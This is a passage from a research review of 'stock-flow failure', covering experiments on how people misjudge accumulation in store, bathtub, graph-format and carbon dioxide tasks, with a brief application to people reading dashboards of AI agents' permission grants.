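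The table also suggests that the story matters. Every version used the same graph and asked equivalent questions, yet 20 of 29 medical students found the maximum for the store and only 2 of 31 found it for blood glucose. One reason may be that the glucose problem isn't a proper stock and flow problem. Its two flows are the production of glucagon and insulin, hormones that raise and lower blood sugar. Neither is measured in units of sugar, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in blood sugar. A student who knew how the body regulates sugar might have had good reason to reject the intended answer. The temperature version has a similar flaw, because its flows are attempts to stay warm and to cool down. In the fluids version, both flows are fluid, and this was the only medical story in which the medical students clearly did better at finding the maximum. Brunstein and colleagues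 didn't test this explanation, but these flaws make the glucose and temperature problems poor tests of whether expertise helps.

### Trying harder

In one experiment, giving students more reason to think hard had no clear effect on their success rate. Cronin and Gonzalez told about half of their 81 students that the researchers would personally inspect their answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools. When asked which minute the store was fullest, 33% answered correctly with this message and 41% without it. For the bank account, 43% answered correctly with the message and 32% without it. On average, the message raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points, give or take 21.

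Cronin and Gonzalez did not measure whether the message made anyone try harder. They relied on its record in persuasion research, where researchers commonly use it to get people to think more carefully. Their experiment was too small to support their conclusion that effort can "safely be ruled out" as an explanation, along with familiarity and complexity.

Cronin and colleagues offered 32 management students at George Mason University a more tangible reward. The students could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, but otherwise had to stay for an hour. Most people finish the task in under ten minutes, so getting it right could save them most of the hour. On their first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% found the emptiest. Among 37 students who weren't given the offer, 19% found the fullest minute and 22% found the emptiest.

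Leaving early is a modest reward, and a wrong first answer mattered little to these students because they could try again straight away. Gonzalez and colleagues paid 50 cents for each correct answer in the blood sugar study and still saw few exact answers, but they had no unpaid group for comparison. None of these experiments shows how people would do with a large sum or their job at stake.

How people use their time may matter more than how much they spend. *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, a 2024 study of how people read graphs of growing quantities, found that asking people to make a forecast first improved their decisions, while spending time reading off the data did not.

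### Learning that an answer is wrong

The 32 students with the chance to leave early also got feedback. The experimenter marked their wrong answers without explaining them, and the students tried the same graph again. Many said they couldn't believe their answers were wrong. Cronin and colleagues write that the number of correct answers rose slowly, and that 81% had found the fullest minute and 84% the emptiest by the sixth attempt, though their table shows those figures at the seventh. The rest were still wrong when the hour ended.

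The table gives these running totals for the fullest minute:

| Attempt | Correct so far (of 32) | Newly correct, out of those still trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 of 32 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 of 27 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 of 23 |
| 4 | 21 | 3 of 14 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 of 11 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 of 10 |
| 7 | 26 | 3 of 9 |

The paper's statistical test compares only the first two attempts and shows no improvement. But 39% of those still trying succeeded on the third attempt, so feedback helped more than the test suggests. Two years later, Brunstein and colleagues described feedback as the only intervention in the paper that had helped, and took this as a sign that experience might reduce the error.

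It is less clear what the students learned. The graph has only a few eye-catching points, such as the peak of each line, the widest gaps and the place where the lines cross. Someone who tried these one by one would eventually reach the right answer, the crossing point, without understanding why it was right. The researchers didn't give the students a new graph afterwards, so they couldn't tell learning from elimination. Outside the laboratory, people also rarely find out within minutes whether each judgement was right.

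### Counting people minute by minute

Cronin and colleagues tested whether people understand accumulation but don't realise that the store task calls for it. They gave 37 George Mason students a warm-up exercise in which ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were inside in each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow.

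Some of the 18 students who counted incorrectly may have misread the question as asking how many people the store gained each minute. But the 18 also did badly on the graph that followed, which showed people entering and leaving over five minutes. None of them found the minute when the store held the most people, and only one found the minute when it held the fewest. Of the 19 who had counted correctly, 10 found the first and 13 found the second. Cronin and colleagues conclude that about half the students had no knowledge of accumulation that the exercise could activate.

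The exercise may still have helped the others. Across all 37 students, 27% found the fullest minute and 38% the emptiest. In a different semester, another 37 students took a similar five-minute task without the warm-up, and 8% and 16% of them did. Apart from repeated feedback, no other change in the paper produced such large gains. However, both gains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07), and the paper's closing discussion lists the exercise among the attempts that had little impact. In a sample this small, a gain of about 20 points is better treated as a reason for further testing. *Stock and Flow Failure* tested a warm-up about guests at a house party, but found its benefit less clear than the benefit of giving people the starting number.

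Nine of the 19 students who could count people minute by minute still couldn't say when the store was fullest, so knowing how to accumulate isn't always enough. Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) point out in *'Out into space?'* that most research has looked for the cause in the task's format or story, and much less has looked at how people solve the problem. In a 2021 study they cite, Aşık and Küçük had people talk through their reasoning as they worked, and traced many failures to people not monitoring and checking their own work, and fewer to a simple lack of mathematical skill. That could explain the nine students who counted correctly and then missed the fullest minute, but it is a less likely explanation for the students who wrote down five fives.

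## What do people do instead of accumulating?

In the half-hour version of the department store task, each likely mistake leads to a different answer. The most people enter in minute 4, entries exceed exits by the most in minute 8, and the store is fullest in minute 13, where the two lines cross. After that, exits exceed entries by the most in minute 17, the most people leave in minute 21, and the store is emptiest in minute 30. A wrong answer therefore gives a good idea of what someone was looking at. Cronin and colleagues counted how many of their 173 graduate students gave each answer.

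| Answer | Fullest minute | Emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76 (44%) | 54 (31%) |
| Largest net inflow (fullest) or net outflow (emptiest) | 50 (29%) | 51 (29%) |
| Most people entering (fullest) or leaving (emptiest) | 6 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| First minute | 0 | 12 (7%) |
| Can't be determined | 29 (17%) | 43 (25%) |
| Anything else, or blank | 12 (7%) | 10 (6%) |

When asked for the minute when the store was fullest, 66 students named a wrong one. Of these, 50 chose minute 8, although the store kept filling for another five minutes. They could find minute 8 only by comparing the lines for people entering and leaving, so they took the people leaving into account but forgot the people already inside. Only six students (3.5% of the whole group) confused the level of the stock with its inflow, which is how the error is commonly summarized.

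The 12 students who chose the first minute as the emptiest were closer to the right answer. They probably saw that the number inside rises and then falls, so it must be lowest at one end, but picked the wrong end.

In the permissions example from the start, grants exceed revocations by the widest margin in week one. Someone who reasoned like the 50 students would conclude that the total peaked that week, at 560. In fact, it keeps rising, to 710.

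### Copying the shape of the flow

Cronin and colleagues attribute these answers to the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock's path over time has the same shape as its inflow or net flow. An answer that names a single minute doesn't show whether someone pictures the whole path that way, so they asked 282 students from a later year of the same MIT course to draw it. Each student got one of eight graphs of people entering and leaving a store over 30 minutes, with no numbers on the vertical axis, and sketched the number of people in the store on a blank graph underneath. A drawing counted as correct if it rose, fell and curved in the right places, whatever its starting point or height.

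| People entering and leaving | Correct drawings | Wrong drawings that copied a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Both constant | 83% | 33% |
| Both falling in parallel | 78% | 56% |
| Entering rises to meet a higher, constant rate of leaving | 58% | 69% |
| Entering rises ever further above a constant rate of leaving | 44% | 89% |
| Entering falls to meet a lower, constant rate of leaving | 56% | 80% |
| Entering rises to meet the rate of leaving, then falls back | 31% | 56% |
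| Entering rises above the rate of leaving, then returns to it | 53% | 57% |
| Entering climbs above the rate of leaving in an S-shape | 19% | 89% |
| All eight | 54% | 71% |

The S-shape was the hardest. The rate of entering starts equal to the rate of leaving, climbs, and levels off at its highest point. The gap between the two rates keeps growing for most of the half hour, so the store should fill faster and faster. Of the 27 students who got this wrong, 24 drew another S, in which the number inside levels off just when the store is filling fastest.

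The 71% is 92 of 130 wrong drawings, and it depends on a loose definition of copying. Seven students whose graph showed the rate of entering falling in a straight line drew the store filling in a straight line. Cronin and colleagues counted these drawings as matches, although they show the inflow upside down. The researchers also counted 12 drawings from two other patterns as matching the net flow but not the inflow. With a constant outflow, the net flow and the inflow have the same shape, so these 12 were probably upside down too. Excluding all 19 drawings lowers the share to 56% (calculated here).

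Some of the remaining matches are also ambiguous. When the rate of entering rises in a straight line above a constant rate of leaving, the number inside should curve upward, but 16 students drew a rising straight line. They may have copied the inflow, or they may have known that the store was filling and not thought about how the rate of filling changed, much like the students who joined correct points with straight lines in the sawtooth bathtub task. Drawings that get the direction wrong are better evidence of copying. In the pattern where more people leave than enter until the very end, 7 of the 16 wrong drawings showed the store filling up, like the rising line for people entering.

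Explanations of where the habit comes from are speculative. Cronin and colleagues suggest that schools may strengthen it, because children practise so many problems in which one quantity is proportional to another, but none of their experiments tested this.

### Forgetting what had already built up

Cronin and Gonzalez had earlier argued that matching patterns is too general an explanation. They think people do calculate something about the stock but use the wrong formula. Instead of adding the net flow to the old stock, they treat the net flow as the stock:

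stock = inflow − outflow

The graph shows how many people enter and leave each minute, but not how many are inside. Cronin and Gonzalez cite research showing that people tend to ignore information a problem doesn't display.

Cronin and Gonzalez tested this by giving the half-hour graph to 36 management undergraduates. Thirty got the fullest minute wrong, and 25 of them chose the minute with the largest net inflow. Of the 31 who got the emptiest minute wrong, 16 chose the minute with the largest net outflow. Both shares are well above the third that Cronin and Gonzalez would expect if people picked at random among the three usual mistakes, which are choosing the largest net flow, choosing the peak of a single line, and answering "cannot be determined".

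These results fit the wrong formula and the correlation heuristic equally well. Someone who believes the stock has the same shape as the net flow will also expect it to peak when the net flow does. Telling the two explanations apart requires a problem in which copying the inflow and subtracting the outflow give different answers.

One of the eight drawing patterns, in which both flows fall in parallel, can distinguish copying the inflow from using the formula. Copying the inflow gives a falling line, while the formula gives a flat one because the difference between the flows never changes. Of the nine wrong drawings, four were flat and one copied the inflow. This favours the formula, though nine drawings are very few.

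Copying the inflow and using the formula also give different answers for the five-minute and 21-minute graphs with parallel rising lines. Copying the inflow would put the fullest moment in the last minute. The formula gives the same number for every minute, so it shows no fullest moment, which could explain why so many people answered "cannot be determined". The formula also produces the 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 that some students wrote in the counting exercise.

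However, the formula predicts people's answers poorly when they get numbers instead of a graph. In the twelve-minute version of the task, the largest surplus is in minute 2. A table makes the subtraction easy, so anyone who believed the formula should have picked minute 2, but hardly anyone did. The figures below are shares of the wrong answers about which minute was fullest.

| Format | Largest net inflow | Can't be determined | Anything else |
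|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Bar graph | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Table | 3% | 58% | 39% |
| Text | 6% | 48% | 46% |

Cronin and colleagues predicted this decline because the largest gap is easy to see between two lines and hard to find in a list. But the decline also limits their explanation, since a firm belief about how stocks behave, whether about shapes or about subtraction, should have led people to minute 2 in every format. Many seem instead to settle on whatever stands out. People given a table or text did about as badly as those given a line graph, so removing the conspicuous wrong answer mostly changed which mistake they made.

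### Seeing the details but not the whole

In *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, Fischer and Gonzalez (2013) object that the correlation heuristic only redescribes the error and doesn't explain it. They propose that people fail because they look at individual minutes (local processing) instead of the overall relation between the two lines (global processing).

They tested 148 American adults online, a third of whom had a four-year degree. Everyone answered two sets of questions about the half-hour graph, in random order. The local set had the usual four questions. In the global set, participants judged whether more people entered or left between minutes 1 and 14 and between minutes 14 and 30, and then whether the number in the store was increasing, decreasing or stable in each period. On the stock questions, 20% and 16% answered correctly in the local set, compared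 with 57% and 77% in the global set.

The enormous gain may partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions. The global questions have three possible answers, so guessing would get a third of them right. They also split the half hour close to the point where the lines cross, which people have to find for themselves in the usual version. Fischer and Gonzalez accept that their global questions contain more information but say they meant to reveal the structure. The comparison does show that many people who can't find the minute when a store is fullest can say whether it is filling or emptying once someone has divided the graph for them.

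Two other tests avoided that problem, but their effects were much smaller. In one, participants saw large shapes made of small ones, such as a square made of little triangles, and judged which of two other figures was more similar to each. Those who tended to match figures by the large shape did slightly better on the store questions (r = 0.21), except in the group that had just practised looking at things as a whole.

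The other test used that practice. Before the task, some people described the overall shape of a US state on a map, while others described where its capital was or named something typical of the state. Among those who then got the local questions first, 24% of the people who had described shapes found the fullest minute, compared with 12% of the others, and 18% found the emptiest, compared with 7%. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.06), even though the tests appear to be one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

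A later pair of studies with 353 students, *How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?*, found that global questions helped, but the benefit disappeared once the questions turned local. The students had apparently not learned a way of looking at graphs that they could apply to the next question.

### Thinking aloud

Researchers can also ask people to say what they are thinking as they work. In *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021) filmed 40 mathematics education students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul as they did this. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking, for example by planning an approach or checking an answer.

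On the department store task, 8 of the 40 students (20%) planned their answers around only one flow. One of them said the store was fullest at minute 4 because the most people entered then. Another 21 (52.5%) looked at the difference between the flows at single moments, and 11 (27.5%) planned to add up the differences or compare areas. Six students answered all four questions correctly on the first attempt, and eight more did so after hearing that something was wrong.

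Eight of the successful students began by looking for the largest difference, then changed course when they noticed the point where the lines cross. One remarked, "I am just focusing on the extremes", and then decided to add the differences cumulatively. This fits Cronin and colleagues' comparison with insight problems, which are hard only until a person finds the right way to see them.

Aşık and Doğança Küçük blame much of the failure on poor monitoring and checking. They saw no checking in 90% of the students and no monitoring in 40%. When told their answer was wrong, many students went back over their calculations without rereading the question, and some insisted they were right. But only four students did any checking, which is too few to show whether checking separates people who succeed from people who fail. The link between planning and success is also less informative than it looks,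 because a student who plans to add up the differences has already solved most of the problem.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands used the same method with business students. *Thinking Aloud While Solving a Stock-Flow Task* (Korzilius, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2014) reports that students did talk about the biggest difference between inflow and outflow at a particular point, and that other kinds of reasoning also led to wrong answers. An earlier conference paper on this work, *In Search of Explanations for Stock-Flow Performance*, describes the typical mistake more precisely as linking the stock to the net flow, which agrees with the minutes the MIT students chose.

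*The Effect of Individual's Characteristics of Decision Making and Judgment*, by Raaijmakers, Korzilius and colleagues, gives counts from what appears to be the same group of students. Of 44 usable recordings, 27 contained only heuristic reasoning, defined as looking at one flow or at the difference between the flows at one point in time. Twelve contained none, and five were mixed. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking tended to use less heuristic reasoning (a correlation of −0.37). This correlation doesn't show whether getting people to think harder would help them, a question for the section on remedies.

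### Spatial ability and consistency

People who find it hard to picture changing shapes might fall back on copying the graph in front of them. Veldhuis and Korzilius tested this in *Seeing with the mind* with 88 highly educated young adults. In one test, participants saw a sheet of paper being folded and punched, and had to work out what it would look like unfolded. Each extra point out of ten raised the odds of a correct answer by 58% on the square-wave bathtub task and by 50% on a task about a bank balance, but made no detectable difference on the department store task. Scores on a test of mentally rotating objects did not predict performance on any of the tasks.

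Spatial ability therefore explains at most part of people's performance, and it doesn't explain performance on the task that researchers use most. It also doesn't explain why men did clearly better than women on most of the tasks, since the two groups had similar scores on both spatial tests.

Veldhuis and Korzilius also checked whether the same people used the correlation heuristic each time. In the department store task, those who used it to find the fullest minute usually used it to find the emptiest as well. Across tasks, the link was weak between the bathtub and the bank balance (0.23) and close to zero between either of those and the department store. In the bathtub task, which offered a choice of six graphs, 11 people chose the one shaped like the net flow and 6 chose the one shaped like the inflow. Another 15 chose a graph with the right peaks and troughs but curves instead of straight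 lines, which neither explanation predicts.

In a small German study, too, performance depended on the task. In *The Attempt to Boost Stock Flow Performance*, Röder had 20 people draw a stock in four bathtub problems and then say when a hotel was fullest and emptiest. They earned an average of 69.5% of the available points for their drawings, but only seven (35%) answered the hotel questions correctly. Partial credit raises the drawing score, so the two percentages exaggerate the gap in understanding. Still, a person who copies the flow in one problem won't necessarily do so in another, so the correlation heuristic looks more like a fallback than a settled belief.

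### Sorting drawings into groups

People usually judge by eye whether a drawing copies a flow. In *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) used a statistical model instead. They pooled data from six studies of 202 Australian psychology students. The students set ten values with sliders to complete the inflow to a stock that rises and then levels off, as in the carbon dioxide and debt experiment by Newell's group. The correct inflow falls from 90 to 40, while copying the stock's rise would take it up to about 160.

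The model treats each line as coming from one of several hidden groups and calculates the probability that each student belongs to each group. Kary and colleagues planned groups for rising lines, falling lines and everything else. After seeing the data, they split the last group into students who drew a flat line and students whose line rose and then dropped abruptly. For all but a few students, the probability of belonging to their most likely group was above 90%.

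When the stock was carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, rising lines outnumbered falling ones by 40 to 69 percentage points (95% interval). When it was personal debt, neither kind was clearly more common. Students given a debt analogy with the carbon dioxide problem drew fewer rising lines relative to falling ones than students given the problem alone. These results aren't independent support for what Newell's group found, because the six studies include that group's experiment.

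The model classifies the shape of each line with high confidence, but it doesn't identify why someone drew it that way. A falling line for spending may, as before, reflect only a dislike of debt. A rising line could also have more than one cause. The inflow had been rising up to the point where students took over, so some may have continued the trend without looking at the stock. A student who believed that the stock equals inflow minus outflow would also make the inflow rise, since the stock rises and the outflow doesn't change. The method gives a more reliable count of the correlation heuristic's typical result, but it doesn't show how many people use the heuristic.

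### "Can't be determined" and confidence

Cronin and colleagues write that most wrong answers are consistent with the correlation heuristic, but many people instead answered "can't be determined". In the twelve-minute task, this was the most common wrong answer about the fullest minute in all four formats. Among their Carnegie Mellon students, who had the half-hour graph, it made up 40% of the wrong answers about the maximum and 53% of those about the minimum. Answers that picked the largest net flow made up 33% and 18%.

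Besides missing the starting number, people may answer "cannot be determined" because they apply the wrong formula and find several minutes tied. To test whether ties matter, Cronin and Gonzalez used a graph with one largest gap between the lines but several tied for smallest. About half of the 23 students in their comparison gave that answer to each question, although Cronin and Gonzalez had expected it to be more common for the emptiest minute than for the fullest. They suggest that people treat the two questions as a pair, so doubt about one makes them doubt the other. Some students may also be admitting that they can't work it out, which is more sensible than naming minute 8.

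Contrary to a common claim, not everyone who makes the error is sure they are right. Cronin and colleagues report that many students were highly confident in wrong answers, but they give no figures and mention only the disbelief of those who heard they were wrong. Several students in Istanbul who got the task wrong said they weren't certain or had probably made a mistake, although they couldn't think of anything better.

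Fischer and Gonzalez measured confidence by replacing the "can't be determined" box with a rating scale. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy on the usual questions (r = 0.004), but when the questions asked whether the store was filling or emptying, more confident people were more likely to be right (r = 0.37).

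## How much of the failure comes from the graphs?

In 2007, Cronin and Gonzalez called the visual representation "the critical source of difficulty", but in a later paper with Sterman they concluded that people make the error however the data are displayed.

In 2007, Cronin and Gonzalez blamed the graph because changing the shape of its lines changed which wrong answers people gave, while they found no effect of story, effort or number of data points. But all three of their experiments used line graphs, so none could show how people would do without one. They asked for tests with text or physical objects. In the later paper, people did no better with text or tables.

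Students in that test answered by writing down a minute, and the text version contained as many numbers as the table, so the test couldn't show whether having to draw the answer or read so many numbers causes errors. Fischer (2015), in *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*, a doctoral thesis at Heidelberg University, argues that both features of the standard tasks hide what people understand.

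### Choosing the answer and drawing it

In *Improving stock-flow reasoning with verbal formats* (2015), Fischer, Degen and Funke showed 107 people graphs of a stock's inflow and outflow and asked questions about the system, such as what the flows must do to keep the stock stable. People first chose from a list of written answers and then drew the same answer on a graph. Significantly fewer got it right when they had to draw it, according to Fischer's thesis.

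The same people answered the same problems by choosing from a list and by drawing, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the list, since some people will recognise a right answer they couldn't have produced, and others will guess. But they had the correct sentence in front of them before they started to draw, which should have made drawing easier.

To keep a stock stable, the inflow must equal the outflow, so the two lines on the graph should lie on top of each other. Some people who had answered that the flows must be equal still drew two parallel lines with a gap between them. Taken literally, this shows a constant surplus or deficit, which would make the stock rise or fall without end. Fischer suggests that people use parallel lines to represent "equal to". If so, some of the people researchers counted as copying the shape of the stock knew that the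 flows had to be equal.

This could affect any task in which people draw a flow for a stock that levels off, including the carbon dioxide and debt problems used by Newell's group. Some of the students who drew a flat inflow above a flat outflow may have meant that the two were equal. But it can't explain why other students drew the inflow rising. It also can't explain why students wrote that the department store was fullest in minute 8, because that question didn't require them to draw anything.

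### Problems with no graph at all

Fischer, Degen and Funke also set problems entirely in words, and most people solved them.

The carbon dioxide example in Fischer's thesis is a fair test of the rule. Emissions are twice as high as absorption and then fall by 30%, and people are asked, "How would atmospheric CO2 concentration react?" If absorption is 100 units a year, emissions fall from 200 to 140, so the concentration keeps rising, but by 40 units a year instead of 100. Anyone who expects a stock to follow its inflow would say the concentration falls. Cronin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the vast majority of adults made that mistake, so when most people solve such problems, it seriously challenges the idea that they don't know how accumulation works.

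However, these problems are much less demanding than the store task. In the carbon dioxide problem, people only have to say which way the concentration moves, without adding up a series of changing flows. The text version of the store task has twelve sentences, starting with "In the first minute, 9 people enter and 8 leave." Only 47% of the MIT students who read it found the minute when the store was fullest, and 42% found the minute when it was emptiest. Both tasks use words instead of graphs, so the absence of a graph can't by itself explain why most people solved the problems that Fischer, Degen and Funke set.

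Stock-flow questions can require three separate abilities. The first is knowing that a stock rises while more enters than leaves. The second is recognising that this rule answers the question, even when the question doesn't mention rising or falling. The third is adding up flows that change over time. The results below come from different groups of people, so only large differences mean much.

| Task | What people have to do | Correct |
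|---|---|---|
| Flows described in words (Fischer, Degen and Funke) | Apply the rule | A majority |
| Store graph, asked whether the number inside is rising or falling in a given period (Fischer and Gonzalez) | Read the graph and apply the rule | 57% and 77% |
| Store graph, asked for the fullest and emptiest minutes (Fischer and Gonzalez) | Also see that the rule gives the answer | 20% and 16% |
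| Twelve minutes of numbers in text (Cronin and colleagues) | See that the rule applies, or keep a running total | 47% and 42% |
| Ten people enter and five leave every minute, asked for the number inside (Cronin and colleagues) | Keep a running total | 51% |

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare because the same people looked at the same graph. Their success depended heavily on what Fischer and Gonzalez asked, although the questions also differed in how easy the answers were to guess. The last row shows that people can know which way a stock is moving without being able to calculate it. Most of the students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 would probably have agreed that a store with ten people entering and five leaving is filling up.

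### The missing starting number

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, a 2012 conference paper by Fischer and Degen, also gives evidence that wording matters. According to its abstract, about 80% of people in an experiment with 277 participants aged 18 to 75 solved purely verbal versions of the problems. The abstract attributes the error largely to the format of earlier tasks.

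Fischer's thesis describes the work in more detail, though it gives the number of participants as 170. In the graph version, people saw how the stock changed over time and had to draw the flows that would produce it. The success rate was 16% with the original design, which showed the past inflow as a line and the outflow as a single dot. It rose to 40% with a design that showed both flows as lines and gave the starting stock. In the text version, based on the department store, giving the starting number raised the success rate from 40% to 80%.

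If this is the 80% in the abstract, it comes from a harder kind of problem than the carbon dioxide example. People read a text full of numbers, and they did well once they knew the starting number. Anyone who applies the rule doesn't need that number, so Fischer reasons that if it matters, people must be trying to calculate a running total.

The MIT results support the idea that the missing number causes many of the wrong answers. Among the students who read the text version, "can't be determined" made up about half of the wrong answers about the fullest minute and 57% of those about the emptiest. If everyone who gave that answer had answered correctly instead, the success rates would have risen from 47% to about 72% and from 42% to about 75% (calculated here). The missing number could explain at most that increase, which would bring the rates close to the 80% that Fischer and Degen found.

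People who saw no graph were just as likely to be put off by the missing number, so graphs aren't the cause. The same calculation for the MIT students who saw a line graph gives about 75% and 69%. The 2012 experiment also doesn't show that words are twice as good as graphs, because the people with text had an easier question. Those with a graph had to work backwards from the stock to the flows and draw them.

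It is also unclear how well people can keep a running total. The 80% figure suggests that most can, but half of the George Mason students failed to keep one over five minutes with constant flows, even though the instructions said the store started empty.

Fischer and Degen suspected that the original graph encouraged people to copy the stock, because the inflow had followed the same path up to that point. One of their changes was to give the inflow a different path, but just as many people copied the stock. Fischer accepts that copying is a robust strategy and not merely a product of the display.

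### Eighteen versions of the store graph

Some line graphs might still be more misleading than others. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, tested this with 957 people recruited online. They drew 18 versions of the store graph, varying when the lines crossed (minute 10, 15 or 20), the ratio of the larger area between the lines to the smaller (two, three or four to one), and whether the larger area came before or after the crossing. In every version the number of people in the store rose to a single peak and then fell. Earlier experiments had changed the path of the stock along with the flows, so it was unclear which of these made a graph harder.

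Participants first judged which area was larger in each of the 18 graphs, and were correct about 98% of the time. Each person then answered the usual four questions about one of the graphs, chosen at random. On the two flow questions, 96% and 93% answered correctly, but only 18% found the fullest minute and 13% the emptiest.

None of the features made a detectable difference to how well people answered the stock questions. About 320 people saw each crossing position, so a simple comparison would probably have revealed a difference of ten points (calculated here). People who were better at judging areas didn't do better on the stock questions, but almost everyone judged areas well, so a link would have been hard to detect.

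Judging which area is larger is the hardest visual step in finding the emptiest minute, and these people had just practised it 18 times. It didn't help them because they didn't realise that the areas had anything to do with the number of people in the store. Among the wrong answers about the fullest minute, 52% named the peak of the inflow or of the net inflow. (The paper itself gives lower percentages because it divides by the errors on all four questions.)

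Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may lie in the stock's own pattern over time, but they didn't vary that pattern, so their experiment didn't test this. Their results rule out the graph features they tested as the cause. But every version was a line graph, so the results don't show how people would do with another kind of display.

### Drawing the flows as things to count

The largest improvement from a new display came in *Does the modification of the representation format affect stock-flow-thinking?*, by Brockhaus, Arnold and colleagues at Chemnitz University of Technology. They gave 90 students three problems, including versions of the square-wave and sawtooth tasks. A third of the students got line graphs, a third got pictures of small tubs of water being poured into and out of a large tub each minute, and a third got pictures of people getting on and off a bus. The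 pictures were meant to turn each minute's flow into a small stock that students could see and count.

Depending on the problem, 57% to 83% of the students given pictures answered correctly, compared with 23% to 30% of those given line graphs. Men did much better than women with line graphs, but the difference almost disappeared with pictures.

The answer sheets differed as well as the displays. Students with line graphs drew the stock on a blank graph, while those with pictures filled in a row of empty tubs or boxes, one for each minute. Filling in the row led students to calculate the stock minute by minute, as Brockhaus and colleagues acknowledge. It also meant they didn't have to draw curves between the points, which many MIT students had got wrong in the sawtooth task. The experiment shows how well students can do with a display and an answer sheet that take them through the calculation,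 but not how much of the gain came from the pictures.

The students didn't apply the approach they had used with the pictures to graphs. All three groups then got two more problems with line graphs and scored about the same. In the tub group, 25 of the 30 students had solved the square-wave problem, but only 11 of those 25 solved the later line-graph problem about water.

A later experiment removed the minute-by-minute answer sheet. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier, in *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, asked 149 students when a village's population was largest and smallest, given its births and deaths. The average share of correct answers was:

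| Display | Correct |
|---|---|
| Line graph | 30% |
| Identical stick figures for births and deaths | 48% |
| Stick figures, with the difference highlighted | 41% |
| Babies for births and coffins for deaths | 53% |
| Babies and coffins, with the difference highlighted | 44% |

Pictures still helped, but by about 20 points instead of 30 to 50, and roughly half the answers were still wrong. Highlighting the difference between births and deaths didn't help, and may have made the answers slightly worse. This makes sense if people mistake the net flow for the stock, because the highlighting draws their attention to the net flow.

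The gain from pictures is similar to the one among the MIT students, who scored 14 to 17 points higher with bars than with lines. That difference was too uncertain to be conclusive on its own, but together the two results make it likely that people do somewhat better when a chart shows a separate amount for each period instead of continuous lines. Tables and text also list separate amounts, but they brought no similar gain. People may need the amounts to be shown visually as well as separately, but no experiment described here tests that.

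*How we conceptualize climate change* offers a theoretical reason why people would understand words better than graphs. In it, Funke and a co-author analyse stocks and flows using force dynamics, an account of how people think about forces acting on and resisting one another. Their recommendations for better displays are predictions that still need testing.

### What this means for people who read charts

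Fischer and her colleagues have shown that a wrong drawing is poor evidence that someone doesn't understand accumulation, and that most people know the basic rule when a problem states it simply. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman have shown that people who can read a graph still fail to work out the stock, and that replacing the graph with the same numbers doesn't fix this. These findings conflict only if stock-flow failure means that people lack the concept of accumulation, which is roughly how Cronin and colleagues interpret it for about half of their students. Many people are better described as knowing the rule but not using it.

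That distinction is little help to someone who supervises a process through charts. If someone asked the administrators whose weekly grants of permissions fell from 100 to 60 while revocations stayed at 40 whether the total rises when they grant more than they revoke, nearly all would presumably say yes. But if their dashboard plots grants and revocations as two lines, they have to think of that question themselves, as the people in the store experiments did. This is an inference from people doing a similar task, since no study described here tested supervisors of AI agents.

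The choice of chart can also matter when nobody has to calculate anything. Using American jobs as an example, Spiller (2019) argues that people draw different conclusions from the same data depending on whether they see stocks or flows. A total that goes from 250 million to 253 million and then 255 million looks like steady growth, but the same figures plotted as yearly gains fall from 3 million to 2 million. In the permissions example, a chart of the weekly net increase would likewise fall from 60 to 20 over the five weeks in which the number of permissions in force climbed from 500 to 700.

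## Does the error affect real decisions and the control of running systems?

The store and bathtub tasks measure what people answer on paper. Researchers have tested far less often whether people who fail these tasks also make worse decisions.

### Cutting carbon dioxide emissions

The best-known argument that the error affects real decisions is about climate policy. Surveys in the early 2000s showed that most Americans considered climate change a serious risk but thought deep cuts in emissions could wait until the harm was clearer. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) suggests that people hold both views because they misjudge accumulation. If the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose and fell with emissions, waiting would be fairly safe, since a later cut would quickly undo the damage. But emissions were about twice removals,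 so even a 40% cut would only have slowed the rise.

In one study, 212 MIT graduate students, all studying science, engineering, mathematics or economics, read a scenario in which the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere levels off. They were asked what emissions and removals would produce it. The amount can level off only if emissions come to equal removals, yet 84% of the students broke this rule, typically by keeping emissions above removals after the amount had levelled off.

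The students were working out what a scenario required, not choosing a policy. They underestimated the necessary cuts, but the experiment does not show that this made them favour delay. Sterman and Booth Sweeney offer that link only as a possible explanation.

Later studies found the same misjudgement in other groups. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, gave a simplified version of the task to 214 people from 49 countries taking a free online course on sustainability. Emissions stood at 36 billion tons a year and uptake by forests and oceans at 18 billion. Participants chose among four graphs of future emissions and uptake. Only 21% picked the right one, about what guessing would give. About 45% picked the graph in which emissions level off, as the stock does, but stay well above uptake.

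In one group, 26% answered correctly on the graphs, and 54% did when asked directly how emissions and uptake must relate for the amount to stabilise. A second group scored 17% on the graphs and 70% when asked the direct question about a bathtub. Most of these people knew the rule but didn't see that it applied to the graphs. Being reminded of it hardly helped, since 28% answered correctly when everyone went back to the graphs. A third group, who had just read an explanation containing everything they needed, did about as well as the rest.

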